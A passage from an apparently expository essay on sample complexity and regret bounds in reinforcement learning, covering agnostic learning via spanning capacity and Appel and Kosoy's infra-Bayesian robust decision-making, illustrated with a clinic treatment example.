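If a weighted sum predicted the values exactly and the environment were deterministic, the number of trials would be polynomial in the number of features. An error of 0.05 makes the problem exponentially harder because it allows so many more environments. The simulation lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent that already has an accurate model. Du and colleagues add that almost any choice of features allows such an example, so the difficulty may arise in practice.

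### Matching the best policy in a given class

Agnostic reinforcement learning avoids assumptions about the environment by lowering the benchmark. The designer supplies a class of policies, Π, and the agent must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π, even if no policy in Π is optimal overall.

Li gives several reasons for this goal. Taking the best policy for each model turns any class of models into an equally large class of policies, but the reverse isn't true. A good policy may also be simple even when the environment is too complicated to model, and guarantees that require a correct model can fail badly when the model is slightly wrong.

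The no-free-lunch bound implies that some policy classes need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. Li measures how difficult a class Π is by its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at a single step of any deterministic environment.

For example, suppose a clinic has two treatments and considers only policies that depart from its standard treatment in a single state. In an environment without randomness, the standard policy visits ten states in ten months. A policy that departs in some other state never gets the chance to do so. The rest depart once, in one of the ten months, and then return to the standard treatment. The policies can therefore reach at most 11 combinations of state and treatment in the last month, however many states there are. Unrestricted policies could reach 2^10 = 1,024.

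If the agent has a simulator, the spanning capacity determines the sample size, apart from factors such as the horizon and the logarithm of the number of policies. At ε = 0.05, with total reward between 0 and 1, the agent needs on the order of 11/ε² = 4,400 samples for the restricted class and 410,000 for the unrestricted one.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity isn't enough to make learning feasible. Li constructs a class for which the required sample size grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. Learning is feasible if the class also has what Li calls the sunflower property, which roughly means that every policy behaves like one of a few core policies except in a small number of states. The clinic's class has this property, with the standard treatment as the core policy.

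The agent may need a number of samples proportional to the spanning capacity, even with a simulator and in an environment where a single distribution covers everything the policies might visit. Methods that learn value functions can take advantage of such an environment, but they have to assume that their class contains the right value function.

Expert advice has a similar limitation. If the agent can ask how good each action would be under the expert's policy, the sample size no longer depends on the spanning capacity, provided the expert's policy belongs to Π. Otherwise, the sample size may grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity.

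The guarantee doesn't cover the approximation error. If the best treatment plan differs from the standard one in two states, the clinic may find the best policy in its class and still do much worse than that plan.

### Models that describe only part of the environment

A designer can also require that some model in the class be true but let models leave parts of the environment unspecified. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent in the physical world can't have an exact description of that world in its model class, because the world is far more complex than the agent.

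In online comments, Vinayak Pathak questions whether this complexity is always an obstacle. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points in which every pair is connected, and the answer, 10 or 1, identifies the function. The example shows that a learner doesn't need to be able to simulate its hypotheses, but this learner starts with a class of two functions that contains the true one, and the designer of a real agent usually has no such class.

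In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. The real environment can use any distribution in the set, and can switch distributions from round to round in response to what the agent has done. A model is true if the environment always uses distributions from the model's sets, so several models can be true at once.

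Suppose treatment B's recovery rate drifts unpredictably between 65% and 90%. The model "B's rate is always at least 65%, and A's could be anything" is true and gives the clinic a reason to choose B, whereas any model that assigns B a fixed rate is false.

The benchmark is the model's maximin value, the highest expected reward that any action guarantees across all the distributions the model allows. In the example this is 0.65. Russell used a similar benchmark for data that never identify the environment. Regret is T times this value minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with the model. If an algorithm has low regret for every model in the class, its average reward will approach or exceed the highest maximin value among the true models.

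Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark over the best policy in hindsight because regret against that policy has a lower bound exponential in the horizon in some problems with many steps.

Their main result extends the decision-estimation coefficient to such models. A class counts as learnable here if some algorithm keeps regret on every model in the class below a constant times T^p, for some p below 1. The class is learnable if the new coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of its radius and the agent can estimate the environment well enough. It is unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. The bounds on the rate aren't tight. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the radius, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), ignoring the effect of estimation error.

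The agent makes its estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside the model's sets. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If the forecasts kept violating a true model, that model's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The total error against a true model is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) for N models, or about 10.6 for a thousand models and δ = 0.05.

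One more bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without this bettor, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 for an action that always gives 0.8, because both values are consistent with the true model "at least 0.7".

For robust versions of MDPs, where each action in each state has a set of possible outcomes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), improving on an earlier bound that grew like T^(2/3). With 10 states, 4 treatments, 10 monthly visits and total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an average regret of 0.05 requires about 160 million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 160,000 for an ordinary MDP. The algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve the same growth in T.

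The benchmark can be too easy to meet. The model "anything can happen" is always true, and its maximin value is zero, so an agent meets that benchmark whatever it does. Suppose treatment A always cures 85% of patients, but the only true models in the class guarantee 55% for A and 65% for B. The agent can give everyone B, see 65% recover and have no regret, although A would have cured 20 more patients in every hundred.

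The designer can raise the benchmark by adding a model in which A cures at least 80%. The estimation error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so for two treatments she could include models with a range of minimum cure rates. When the problem has many steps, there are far too many partial descriptions to include, so she again has to choose which ones matter.

Irreversible choices can also make the benchmark trivial. In the problem with two buttons, either button gives no reward if the agent has already pressed the wrong one. A model's sets have to hold after every history, so every true model allows both buttons to give no reward. The maximin value is then zero, and an agent that presses the wrong button has no regret.

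Pathak suggests another way to use a set of priors. The benchmark would still be the best decision in the real environment, and the agent would minimise its average shortfall under the least favourable prior in the set. If the set contains every prior, this is the ordinary worst case over environments, and if it contains only one, it is the Bayesian average. If the agent's priors give the first button a probability between 80% and 95% of being right, the agent would press it, with an average shortfall of at most 0.2.
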